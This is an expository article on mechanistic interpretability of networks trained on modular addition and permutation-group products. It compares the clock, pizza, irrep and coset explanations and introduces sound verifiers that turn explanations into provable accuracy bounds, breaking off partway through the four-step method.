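# Modular-Arithmetic and Group-Operation Networks as Test Cases for Verified Interpretability

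## Modular addition, finite groups and why they became the test case

Modular-addition networks are small neural networks trained to add two whole numbers and output the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. Group-operation networks generalise this task to finite groups, which are mathematical structures with a single rule for combining their elements. The network takes two elements of a group and must output the element that the rule yields. A line of ordinary code can do either task perfectly, and researchers train these networks to study how they work. From 2023 on, they worked out in growing detail how the weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) produce the right answers. In 2024, some of them began turning such explanations into mathematical proofs that a particular trained network answers correctly on at least a stated share of its inputs.

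This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Anyone with a network's file can read its weights, but they result from many small corrections during training rather than an engineer's design, and the numbers alone give little hint of the procedure they carry out. A mechanistic explanation describes that procedure as an algorithm stated in terms of the weights. Researchers usually describe it through features, the quantities that a network computes internally, and circuits, the sets of weights that compute one feature from others. The field has difficulty telling correct explanations from attractive ones. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) observe that many studies rely on human intuition to judge explanations, and they cite findings that commonly used interpretations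 were imprecise or incomplete.

### The two tasks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12. For a general modulus p, the inputs a and b are integers from 0 to p − 1, and the correct output is a + b when that sum is below p and a + b − p otherwise. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used p = 113, which gives an addition table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells.

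The network receives each remainder as a separate symbol, coded as a list of p entries with a single 1 in it, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 follows 4 or lies closer to 6 than to 60. The researcher writes out the whole table, trains the network on some of the cells and checks its answers on the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which studied a range of such tables, compares the task to a Sudoku puzzle. Nanda and colleagues' main network trained on 30% of the cells.

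If the symbols carry no meaning, then two tables that differ only in their labels are the same task. For example, the nonzero remainders modulo 5 can be listed as 1, 2, 4 and 3, which are the successive powers of 2 starting from 2⁰. Multiplying 2 by 4 gives 8, which is 3 modulo 5, and this amounts to adding the exponents 1 and 2 to get 3. Multiplication of these remainders is therefore addition modulo 4 with different labels, and Power and colleagues point out that the same holds for every prime p and addition modulo p − 1. Consistent with this, they found that modular subtraction and modular division needed about the same amount of training data. A network can learn only the pattern in such a table, and group theory is the mathematics of the patterns that concern us here.

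A group is a set with a rule, written ⋆, that combines any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, meaning that (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z equals x ⋆ (y ⋆ z). One element, the identity e, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give e. The remainders modulo p form a group under addition. The identity is 0, and the inverse of a is p − a, except that 0 is its own inverse. Mathematicians call this the cyclic group because adding 1 repeatedly goes through every element and returns to the start.

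The other standard example is S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and here the order matters. For example, swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The table for S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, made S5 their main example, partly because every finite group is contained in some group of permutations. They infer that understanding how permutations combine means understanding, in theory, how the elements of any group combine. But this fact about groups does not guarantee that networks trained on small and large groups compute in the same way, so they also trained networks on six other groups.

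### The network as a formula

The simplest network for these tasks has one hidden layer of neurons between input and output. Wu and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to this:

score(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[ lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) ]

Here x and y are the two inputs, z is a candidate answer, and the sum runs over the hidden neurons. Neuron i adds a number for the left input, lᵢ(x), to a number for the right input, rᵢ(y). ReLU keeps this sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The number uᵢ(z) sets how strongly the neuron's output counts for or against z. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest total score. In the actual program, each input first passes through two successive weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, so multiplying the matrices together beforehand does not change the output.

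The difficult part of these networks is the ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. Without it, the score for a candidate answer z would be a number that depends on x and z, plus another that depends on y and z, plus the bias. Summed over every pair in the modular-addition table, the scores of the right answer x + y would contain the same terms as the scores of the wrong answer x + y + 1, in a different order. The two totals would be equal, so the right answer could not score higher for every pair. All the combining of x with y, beyond adding their separate contributions, therefore happens in the ReLU. Researchers explained this part last, and *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the final black box in these networks.

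The formula also lets us treat each neuron's weights as functions on the group. For a fixed neuron, lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ each assign a number to every group element, so each is a list of 113 numbers for addition modulo 113 and 120 numbers for S5. Chughtai and colleagues gave their main S5 network 128 hidden neurons, which makes 384 such functions. Explaining the network means describing the shapes of these functions and why they combine to give the correct z the highest score.

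Some of the studies use a transformer, the architecture of language models. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the input to another. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 hidden neurons. The attention heads seem to matter little for these tasks. Chughtai and colleagues dropped them because the earlier work had found them irrelevant in practice. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant one half. Their network's scores then reduce, to a good approximation, to the sum above with the left and right functions equal, which suits addition because a + b equals b + a.

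A small case shows the formula at work. Any permutation is either even or odd, according to the number of swaps it takes to produce it. Let s(x) be +1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one; then s(x ⋆ y) = s(x) · s(y). A network can do this multiplication with four neurons:

ReLU[s(x) + s(y)] + ReLU[−s(x) − s(y)] − ReLU[s(x) − s(y)] − ReLU[s(y) − s(x)] = 2 · s(x) · s(y)

If the two signs agree, one of the first two terms equals 2 and the rest are 0; if they differ, one of the last two equals 2 and is subtracted. When each neuron's output weight is s(z), or −s(z) for the subtracted terms, the score is 2 · s(x) · s(y) · s(z). That is +2 for the 60 candidates of the right parity and −2 for the other 60. Chughtai and colleagues found that seven neurons in their main S5 network perform this calculation. It rules out only half of the candidates, so the network needs other functions that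 can tell all 120 permutations apart.

### Irreducible representations, sines and cosines

The function s turns permutations into numbers so that combining permutations becomes multiplying numbers. A representation does the same with square matrices. It assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every group element g so that ρ(x ⋆ y) = ρ(x)ρ(y). Chughtai and colleagues guess that representations suit neural networks because multiplying vectors by matrices is a network's standard operation.

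The obvious representation of S5 uses 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle the five coordinates of a vector just as the permutation shuffles five objects. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so we can split off its direction and keep the remaining four dimensions. The representation on those four dimensions cannot be split further, which makes it an irreducible representation, or irrep. It is called the standard irrep. S5 has seven irreps: the trivial one, which sends every permutation to 1; the sign function s; two of dimension four; two of dimension five; and one of dimension six.

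The squares of these dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the size of the group. An irrep of dimension d consists of d × d matrices, and each of the d² positions in the matrix gives one function on the group. Every function on S5 is a weighted sum of these 120 functions in exactly one way, which is why there are as many of them as there are group elements. A researcher can therefore compute what share of any weight vector in an S5 network belongs to each irrep.

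For the cyclic group the building blocks are familiar from school. Assign to the number a the rotation of the plane by the angle 2πka/p, where k is a fixed whole number. Its matrix has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), with θ = 2πka/p. To rotate for a and then for b is to rotate for a + b, and an angle that passes the full circle starts again from zero, which is just what addition modulo p requires. Written out entry by entry, the product of two such matrices gives the addition formulas of trigonometry. With w = 2πk/p, the first of them reads:

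cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

The number k is the frequency. For p = 113 the frequencies from 1 to 56 give different irreps, and higher ones repeat them with the rotation reversed. Each contributes a cosine and a sine, which makes 112 functions, and the constant function brings the total to 113. Splitting a weight vector into these parts is the discrete Fourier transform, the same operation that splits a sound into its pitches. (Those who allow complex numbers write each rotation as the single number e^(iθ) and call the cyclic irreps one-dimensional. The content is the same.)

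Nanda and colleagues applied this transform to their network's weights and found that the network computed its answers with only five of the 56 frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They called these the key frequencies.

### From grokking to reverse engineering

Interpretability researchers took up these networks because of grokking, a late jump from memorising to generalising during training. Power and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, named the effect after training small transformers on tables for addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, for several polynomials and for products in S5. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and answered that half almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. It got hardly any of the other half right until step 100,000, and came near perfection only at about step 1,000,000.

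The run is an extreme case. Power and colleagues had switched off weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training, to show how late the jump can come. When the network trained on more of the table, success on the training and held-out parts tended to rise together. Still, the training curves could not show what changes inside the network while its performance on the training cells stays the same. A plot of the output weights after training on modular addition gave a clue, because the remainders lay around a circle.

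Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. Knowing the mechanism, they could measure its growth during training, and they found that it builds up gradually, well before accuracy on unseen inputs jumps. Modular addition has since become what Yip and colleagues call a "classic testbed".

Grokking also occurs outside these tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on algorithmic ones. Researchers interested only in late generalisation could therefore study other tasks. Interpretability researchers stayed with modular addition and groups for reasons to do with checking explanations.

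### What the tasks offer that a language model does not

By contrast, in a well-known 2022 circuit study, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, handles indirect objects. After a text such as "Anna and Tom left the shop, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Chughtai and colleagues describe the study as reverse engineering a large subgraph of GPT-2, and note that it covered only this one model.

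A researcher can list every input of a group-operation network. The accuracy of an S5 network is the number of correct answers divided by its 14,400 input pairs, with no sampling error. One can also compare an explanation's predictions with the network's behaviour on every pair, which reveals any mismatch. Sentences cannot be checked this way, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Researchers studying a circuit in GPT-2 therefore have to test it on a sample, and an explanation that fails on some rare kind of sentence can pass every test they run. Wu and colleagues call the exhaustive check intractable in any real-world setting.

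Each modular addition problem also has one correct answer. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. A researcher studying GPT-2 may expect "Anna" as the next word, but "the" or "his" could also continue the sentence, so any score for the circuit depends on the sentence pattern and comparison the researcher chose. Furthermore, a modular addition network does nothing else, so a weight that the explanation leaves out is either noise or a gap in the explanation. In GPT-2, such a weight could also be used for a different kind of text, and the researcher cannot easily tell which of these is the case. This matters for a proof because a guarantee about the network's output has to cover the effect of every weight, explained or not.

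Representation theory also supplies a complete list of candidate features before anyone has trained a network. In the left-input weights of Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, the standard irrep accounted for 93.0% of the variation and the sign irrep for 6.95%, with nothing measurable left for the others. Because the irreps form a complete set, any list of 120 numbers can be split into them, even random numbers. The evidence is the concentration in these two irreps, since in random weights the standard irrep would account for only about 13% of the variation and the sign irrep for less than 1%.

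The theory does not predict which candidates a given network will use. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starting weights. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. The standard irrep was more common than the other four-dimensional irrep, and they had no explanation for the difference. A list of features also does not show how the neurons combine them, but a researcher who has one knows what to look for and can tell when they have examined everything on it. No such list exists for GPT-2. Researchers find its components by trial, name them, and have no independent way of knowing whether they have found them all.

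Some arithmetic tasks, like language, lack this advantage. Power and colleagues also tried the rule "x/y if y is odd, otherwise x − y", which is not a group operation. Their networks learned it, but we can no longer use the representation theory of a single group to predict their features. With the rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

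Finally, these tasks are attractive because they need little compute. Power and colleagues remark that researchers can reproduce such experiments quickly on a single GPU, and later studies used this speed to train populations of networks.

| Study | Operation | Cells in the table | Networks trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | products in S5 | 14,400 | 50 |
| Yip and colleagues | addition modulo 59 | 3,481 | 151 |
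| Wu and colleagues | products in S5 | 14,400 | 100 |

Numbers like these make it less likely that researchers will mistake one network's behavior for a general rule. The main S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used only two of the six non-trivial irreps, and they found three more in other networks. Had they studied only the first network, they would have described a real mechanism but mistaken it for the full range. The GPT-2 study ran this risk. For language models, Chughtai and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on MultiBERT, a published set of models that differ in their random starting weights. This is only a partial remedy, because training those models cost money and each would need its own laborious analysis.

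Each of these conveniences makes the tasks unlike language modelling, and a sceptic can say that researchers picked the tasks for being easy. A more immediate difficulty is that proof seems unnecessary when every input can be listed. Wu and colleagues checked all 14,400 pairs in about two seconds per network on average. The check gives the exact accuracy, whereas a proof of the kind they constructed gives a lower bound, which can at best equal it. There is still a reason to construct proofs, because the exhaustive check requires no knowledge of how the network works; Yip and colleagues class it as an interpretation with "zero understanding". A proof that takes less computation than the check has to use a correct account of the structure in the weights.

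## Four explanations offered without proof

In 2023, four research teams published explanations of how these networks get their answers, two for modular addition and two for S5 and similar groups. None included a proof. The evidence was mostly variance explained and ablation. Variance explained is the share of the variation in a set of numbers, such as the network's scores, that a formula reproduces. Ablation means deleting or replacing part of a network and measuring how much worse it performs.

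### The clock

The first explanation came from Nanda and colleagues, for their transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They called the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave it the name "clock", because it adds numbers by adding angles. For one frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, it runs as follows:

1. The input weights turn a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and do the same for b.
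2. The attention and hidden layers combine the two points into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the addition formulas of trigonometry prescribe.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up these cosines over its key frequencies to get the score of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If p is prime, this happens only when c is the correct answer.

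Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. Neighbouring numbers are 72° apart on the circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The addition formulas give (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 for the cosine of the sum and (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59 for the sine. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, where the number 2 sits, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5. The five candidates then get these scores:

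| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer here, with a lead of 0.69, but the lead shrinks quickly as p grows. With p = 59, the nearest wrong answer is only about 6° away on the circle and scores 0.994, which leaves a lead of about 0.006. Slight imperfections in the weights could make that wrong answer score higher. A second frequency places the same numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. With p = 113, a single frequency gives a lead of 0.0015. If the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong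 answer would score above 2.6.

The clearest evidence came from the output weights, a matrix that maps 512 neurons to 113 scores. Nanda and colleagues could reconstruct it from ten patterns, the cosine and sine of each of the five key frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each pattern has its own set of weights on the neurons. When the neurons' outputs were summed with those weights, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each sum. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

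The ablations tested how removing parts of the network changed its loss, the penalty that training minimises. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while guessing blindly among 113 answers would give 4.7. Keeping only the ten predicted directions in the neurons' output halved the loss, whereas removing only those ten raised it to 5.27. Removing everything but the key frequencies from the scores cut the loss by 70%. So the parts that the explanation omits seem to have been slightly harmful noise, at least on average over the inputs.

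Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the network multiplies. The addition formulas require products such as cos(wa) · cos(wb), which no single ReLU neuron can compute. They found that a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. But they fitted the formula to the neurons' outputs rather than deriving it from the weights. This is why Yip and colleagues count the hidden layer as a black box in the clock account.

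The clock algorithm describes some networks that have grokked modular addition, but it is still the usual account of these networks in general. For example, a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recover from them.

### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and behaved like a clock. The other had constant attention, which adds the two inputs together in fixed proportions before they reach the hidden layer. This second network also placed the numbers on circles, but its scores did not fit the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues proposed a different algorithm:

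1. Place a and b on the circle, as the clock does.
2. Take the midpoint between them. Its coordinates are cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2).
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance from the centre. This gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| times the pair cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)).
4. Compare the result with each candidate c, which gives the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

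In the example modulo 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is at 252°, 0.81 from the centre. Doubling 252° gives 504°, the same direction as 144°, so the answer is again 2. The sum 1 + 1 is also 2, and its midpoint is at 72°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling 72° also gives 144°. In general, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc.

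The pizza's scores are the clock's multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 0 + 2 modulo 5 this distance is 0.31, so the scores shrink to less than a third of the clock's. If the two inputs are exactly opposite, the distance is zero and the method fails. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. When p is odd, no two inputs are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, two numbers that differ by 29 have a midpoint 0.027 from the centre, and the lead of 0.006 falls to about 0.00015.

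Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by deleting all but one circle from the input weights. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b, as the factor implies. With three circles, its accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on the others. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. For each circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

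Zhong and colleagues also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input. In the constant-attention network, the responses to a and b were 99% similar, against 33% in the other network. The clock's multiplication would generally make them differ. The similarity is weaker evidence for the pizza, because adding the inputs in fixed proportions largely forces it, whatever the hidden layer does afterwards. Zhong and colleagues treat the dependence on a − b as the decisive sign.

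For each main circle, the network also had a weaker one at double the frequency. Points half a turn apart on the first circle coincide on the second, so the second works well on the inputs where the first fails. Zhong and colleagues thought these circles contributed little by the end of training, since they gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Yip and colleagues later concluded that networks of this design do use the doubled frequencies to compensate where the pizza algorithm fails.

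Small changes in width or in the strength of attention could switch a network between the clock and pizza algorithms. Some networks used neither, and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Finding that one network uses the clock algorithm is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm another uses, even if both were trained on the same task and data.

The hidden layer has to double the angle, and this is again the unexplained step. Zhong and colleagues argue that the pizza algorithm suits ReLU networks because it needs only absolute values, and two neurons can produce one: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This makes the doubling plausible but doesn't show how a few hundred neurons with particular weights carry it out. Yip and colleagues point out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by brute force, running the hidden layer on every possible input. Yip and colleagues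 later derived it from the weights by treating the layer as a numerical integral.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues generalised the clock to all finite groups. For an irrep ρ, their algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) and multiplies them to get ρ(x ⋆ y). It then scores each candidate z by multiplying this matrix by ρ(z⁻¹) and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The trace of a d × d matrix from an irrep is at most d, and it equals d only for the identity matrix. The correct z makes the product the identity matrix, so no candidate can score higher.

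For the cyclic group, the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ. The score is therefore twice the clock algorithm's cosine, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

In the standard irrep of S5, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. A candidate z therefore scores the number of objects that z and x ⋆ y send to the same place, minus one. The right answer agrees on all five objects and scores 4. A candidate that differs from it by a single swap agrees on three and scores 2. The sign irrep widens the right answer's lead by lowering this candidate's score, because the two have opposite parity.

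Chughtai and colleagues ran much the same tests on their main S5 network as Nanda and colleagues had run on addition. The traces of the sign and standard irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the standard irrep from the scores raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.23, far worse than guessing. Removing the sign irrep instead raised it to 0.0006. They also recovered the matrices ρ(x ⋆ y) of the standard irrep from the hidden layer's outputs, almost without error.

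The results for individual neurons are less convincing than the total variance explained suggests. Chughtai and colleagues report that the entries of ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(x ⋆ y) together explain 88% of the variance in the 119 neurons that use the standard irrep. The inputs, ρ(x) and ρ(y), account for 39.6% and 37.1%, while the product ρ(x ⋆ y), which solves the task, accounts for only 11.3%. Deleting the product raised the loss to 7.55 and deleting the rest did not change the loss, so the product clearly matters. But a theory in which neurons multiply matrices should explain why the product accounts for so little of the variance in their output.

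Chughtai and colleagues answer that ReLUs can only approximate multiplication and leave by-products. They worked out the multiplication only for the sign irrep, with the four-neuron sum given earlier, and expected something similar for larger matrices. For entries that are −1, 0 or 1, they suggested the same sum with 1 subtracted inside each ReLU. This multiplies such numbers correctly, but their main network cannot be doing exactly this, because its hidden layer had no constant term to subtract. So here too the hidden layer remained unexplained, apart from the seven sign neurons.

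The fit was also looser in other networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained 20 attention-free networks on groups that are not cyclic, including S5, S6 (the permutations of six objects) and the symmetries of regular polygons. The traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores of one S5 network and between 34.5% and 64.2% in the other 19, compared with 92.7% to 98.3% in their eight attention-free networks on cyclic groups. They attribute the gap to by-products of approximate multiplication and do not treat it as evidence against their explanation. They may be right, but these networks answered almost perfectly, and in several of them the traces explained less than half of the variance in the scores that produced the answers.

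### Neurons that are constant on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up for S5 and S6 and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation starts from subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups under the same operation. Combining every element of a subgroup H with one fixed element g of the group gives a coset, written H ⋆ g or g ⋆ H depending on which side g is on. The cosets of H on one side divide the group into non-overlapping parts of equal size.

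For example, 24 of the 120 permutations in S5 leave object 1 in place, and they form a subgroup. Applying one of these and then a permutation that sends 1 to 5 gives a permutation that also sends 1 to 5. The 24 permutations that send 1 to 5 are therefore a coset, and so are the 24 that send 1 to 2, and so on. There are 25 such sets, one for each choice of starting place and destination.

Stander and colleagues noticed that the number that an input contributes to a neuron often depends only on which coset the input belongs to. They give an example of a neuron that tests whether x ⋆ y, meaning x first and then y, sends 1 to 5. Its left function depends only on where x sends 1, and its right function only on which object y sends to 5:

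| Object j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value if x sends 1 to j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value if y sends j to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose x sends 1 to 2. If y sends 2 to 5, the product sends 1 to 5, and the values 2 and −2 cancel. If y sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron is active, which shows that the product does not send 1 to 5. If y sends 1 to 5, the product does not send 1 to 5 either, but the sum is −2 and the ReLU turns it into zero. An active neuron therefore rules out the coset, but an inactive neuron is possible whether or not the product is in the coset. A second neuron with all signs reversed is active in exactly the cases that the first one misses, so both neurons output zero only if the product sends 1 to 5.

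With such a pair of neurons for each of the 25 sets, the network can identify the product. Each active pair lowers the scores of all the permutations in its set. The product is never in a set whose pair is active, but every other permutation is in at least one such set, because it sends some object to the wrong place.

To test how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups (156 for S5 and 1,455 for S6) for the one whose cosets best accounted for its values. Their measure is the sum of the variances within each coset divided by the neuron's total variance, so it is 0 for a function that is constant on each coset. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing all neurons that scored 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks,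 and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

They then altered the trained S5 networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the neurons work by cancellation:

| Change | Expected effect | Mean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the left and right input weights | Failure, because the two inputs use different cosets | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | None, because sums of zero stay zero | 100% |
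| Reverse the sign of the left input only | Failure, because the values no longer cancel | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Improvement, because one neuron can do the work of two | 100% |

In the last case the average loss also fell, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues consider this strong evidence because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. Wu and colleagues later examined how much such interventions can establish.

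The coset account explains more of the hidden layer than the other three because it specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel. It is less detailed about what happens when they don't. In the example, the two neurons together can give 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a product outside the coset, and Stander and colleagues treat all of these values simply as "not zero". But the values determine the margin by which the right answer leads, so a proof about accuracy would have to account for them.

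### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. used the same architecture on the same task but made conflicting claims. Apart from the sign irrep, Stander et al. found no evidence that the input weights act as a table of irrep matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies such matrices.

Much of the original evidence does not distinguish between them. The left values in the example, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, depend only on where x sends 1, and they add up to zero. Any function with these two properties is a weighted sum of entries from the matrices of the standard irrep. A researcher who splits the neuron's weights into irreps will therefore find only the standard irrep, whether or not the network multiplies matrices. The scores do not distinguish between the explanations either. Stander and colleagues argue that the network in effect counts the cosets that the product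 and a candidate share. For the 25 sets in the example, this count is the number of objects that the two permutations send to the same place, which equals the trace of the standard irrep plus one.

The values of individual neurons do support the coset explanation. A typical weighted sum of entries from the standard irrep takes many different values over the 120 permutations, but the neuron in the example takes only five. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives no reason to expect so few. They had seen a hint of this pattern in a plot of their input weights, where clusters matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. But they could not easily tell whether the clusters meant anything, because the plotting method is partly random and the subgroup changed from run to run.

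Stander and colleagues add that cosets and irreps do not correspond one to one. Neurons that use the cosets of one 10-element subgroup behave identically but can fall under either of two irreps, depending on the training run, so the matrix account would class them as different circuits. The output weights suggest the same thing, with an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons that use the same coset and about zero between neurons that only use subgroups of the same type.

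This shows that an explanation can pass a long series of ablations and still be wrong about what the neurons do. It does not show that irreps are irrelevant, since ablating them destroys the network's performance. Stander and colleagues write that even in this simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". Wu and colleagues later found structure connecting irreps with cosets, which both groups had missed. They could not derive a useful accuracy bound from the two earlier explanations alone that took less computation than brute force.

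## What counts as verifying an explanation

Stander and colleagues correctly predicted the effects of four changes to their networks, but their explanation did not yield a useful accuracy bound. To predict that accuracy will collapse after a change, a researcher needs to be right about what the neurons mainly do. A bound is harder to get because it must also account for everything the explanation leaves out, including small irregularities in the weights. To guarantee that a network answers at least 95% of its inputs correctly, the researcher must show that these omissions cause errors on at most 5% of inputs.

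*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to derive such guarantees from explanations, and Wu and colleagues adapted the method to group operations.

### Verifiers and soundness

The method relies on a program that Wu and colleagues call a verifier. It takes the network's weights θ, the group G and the explanation π. The researcher has to write π as data, for instance as a list that assigns an irrep to each neuron. The program returns a number V(θ, G, π). If α(θ, G) is the network's true accuracy, the verifier must satisfy

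V(θ, G, π) ≤ α(θ, G) for all weights θ and all explanations π.

This property is soundness, and it has to hold for false explanations as well as true ones. Otherwise π could consist only of the claim that the accuracy is 100%, and the verifier could copy that number. A sound verifier can use the explanation only as a hint and must check its consequences against the weights.

Finding the factors of 8,051 may take a long search, but a single multiplication checks the claim that they are 83 and 97. Similarly, an explanation of a network can take months to find and a second for a program to check.

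Wu and colleagues give two simple examples of sound verifiers, neither of which uses the explanation. The vacuous verifier returns 0 for every network, which is a valid lower bound because accuracy cannot be below 0%. The brute-force verifier runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy.

### Tightness and compactness

Other verifiers fall between these extremes and can be compared by their tightness and compactness. Tightness is how close the bound comes to the true accuracy, which Gross and colleagues measure as the ratio of the two. Compactness is how little computation the verifier needs. Gross and colleagues count floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers) and work out how the count grows with the size of the task. For a group with |G| elements and a network with m hidden neurons, brute force computes |G| scores for each of |G|² pairs,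 so the number of operations grows as m|G|³. Wu and colleagues looked for verifiers whose computation grows only as m|G|².

The time spent finding an explanation does not count towards its compactness, as Jason Gross said in an interview on episode *40* of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025). He also explained that a verifier with no understanding of the network can run it on half of the inputs and count the other half as wrong, which gives an accuracy bound of up to 50% with half the compute of brute force. Other fractions work the same way, up to the network's true accuracy. An explanation that gives a bound of 40% with 60% of the compute of brute force therefore contributes nothing.

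A proof that checks fewer cases than brute force is a useful test of an explanation, even when the network is small enough to check every input. The verifier has to infer the results for the cases it doesn't check, and that inference is valid only if the weights have the structure that makes the cases alike.

Suppose a researcher claims that a network for addition modulo 113 treats its two inputs identically, so that each neuron's left and right functions are equal. The verifier can check this with 113 comparisons per neuron. If they all match, the pair (a, b) must get the same scores as (b, a), so checking 6,441 pairs is enough to cover all 12,769. If the claim is false, at least one comparison fails, and the verifier has no grounds for skipping any pairs.

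Some shortcuts rely on facts about every network with a given architecture, so not all savings in proof length count in favour of an explanation of one network. People can therefore dispute how well proof length measures understanding. But brute force is clearly the wrong standard for explanations. Gross points out in the slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* that a record of the network's computation on every input is a perfectly faithful explanation but useless for many purposes. If researchers asked an automated system for faithful explanations without measuring their length, it could return that record.

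### From an explanation to a bound in four steps

Trained weights rarely have the predicted structure exactly, so a verifier has to work with an explanation that is only approximately true. Wu and colleagues' verifiers do this in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network, a copy of the trained one in which the weights have the values that the explanation predicts.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one.
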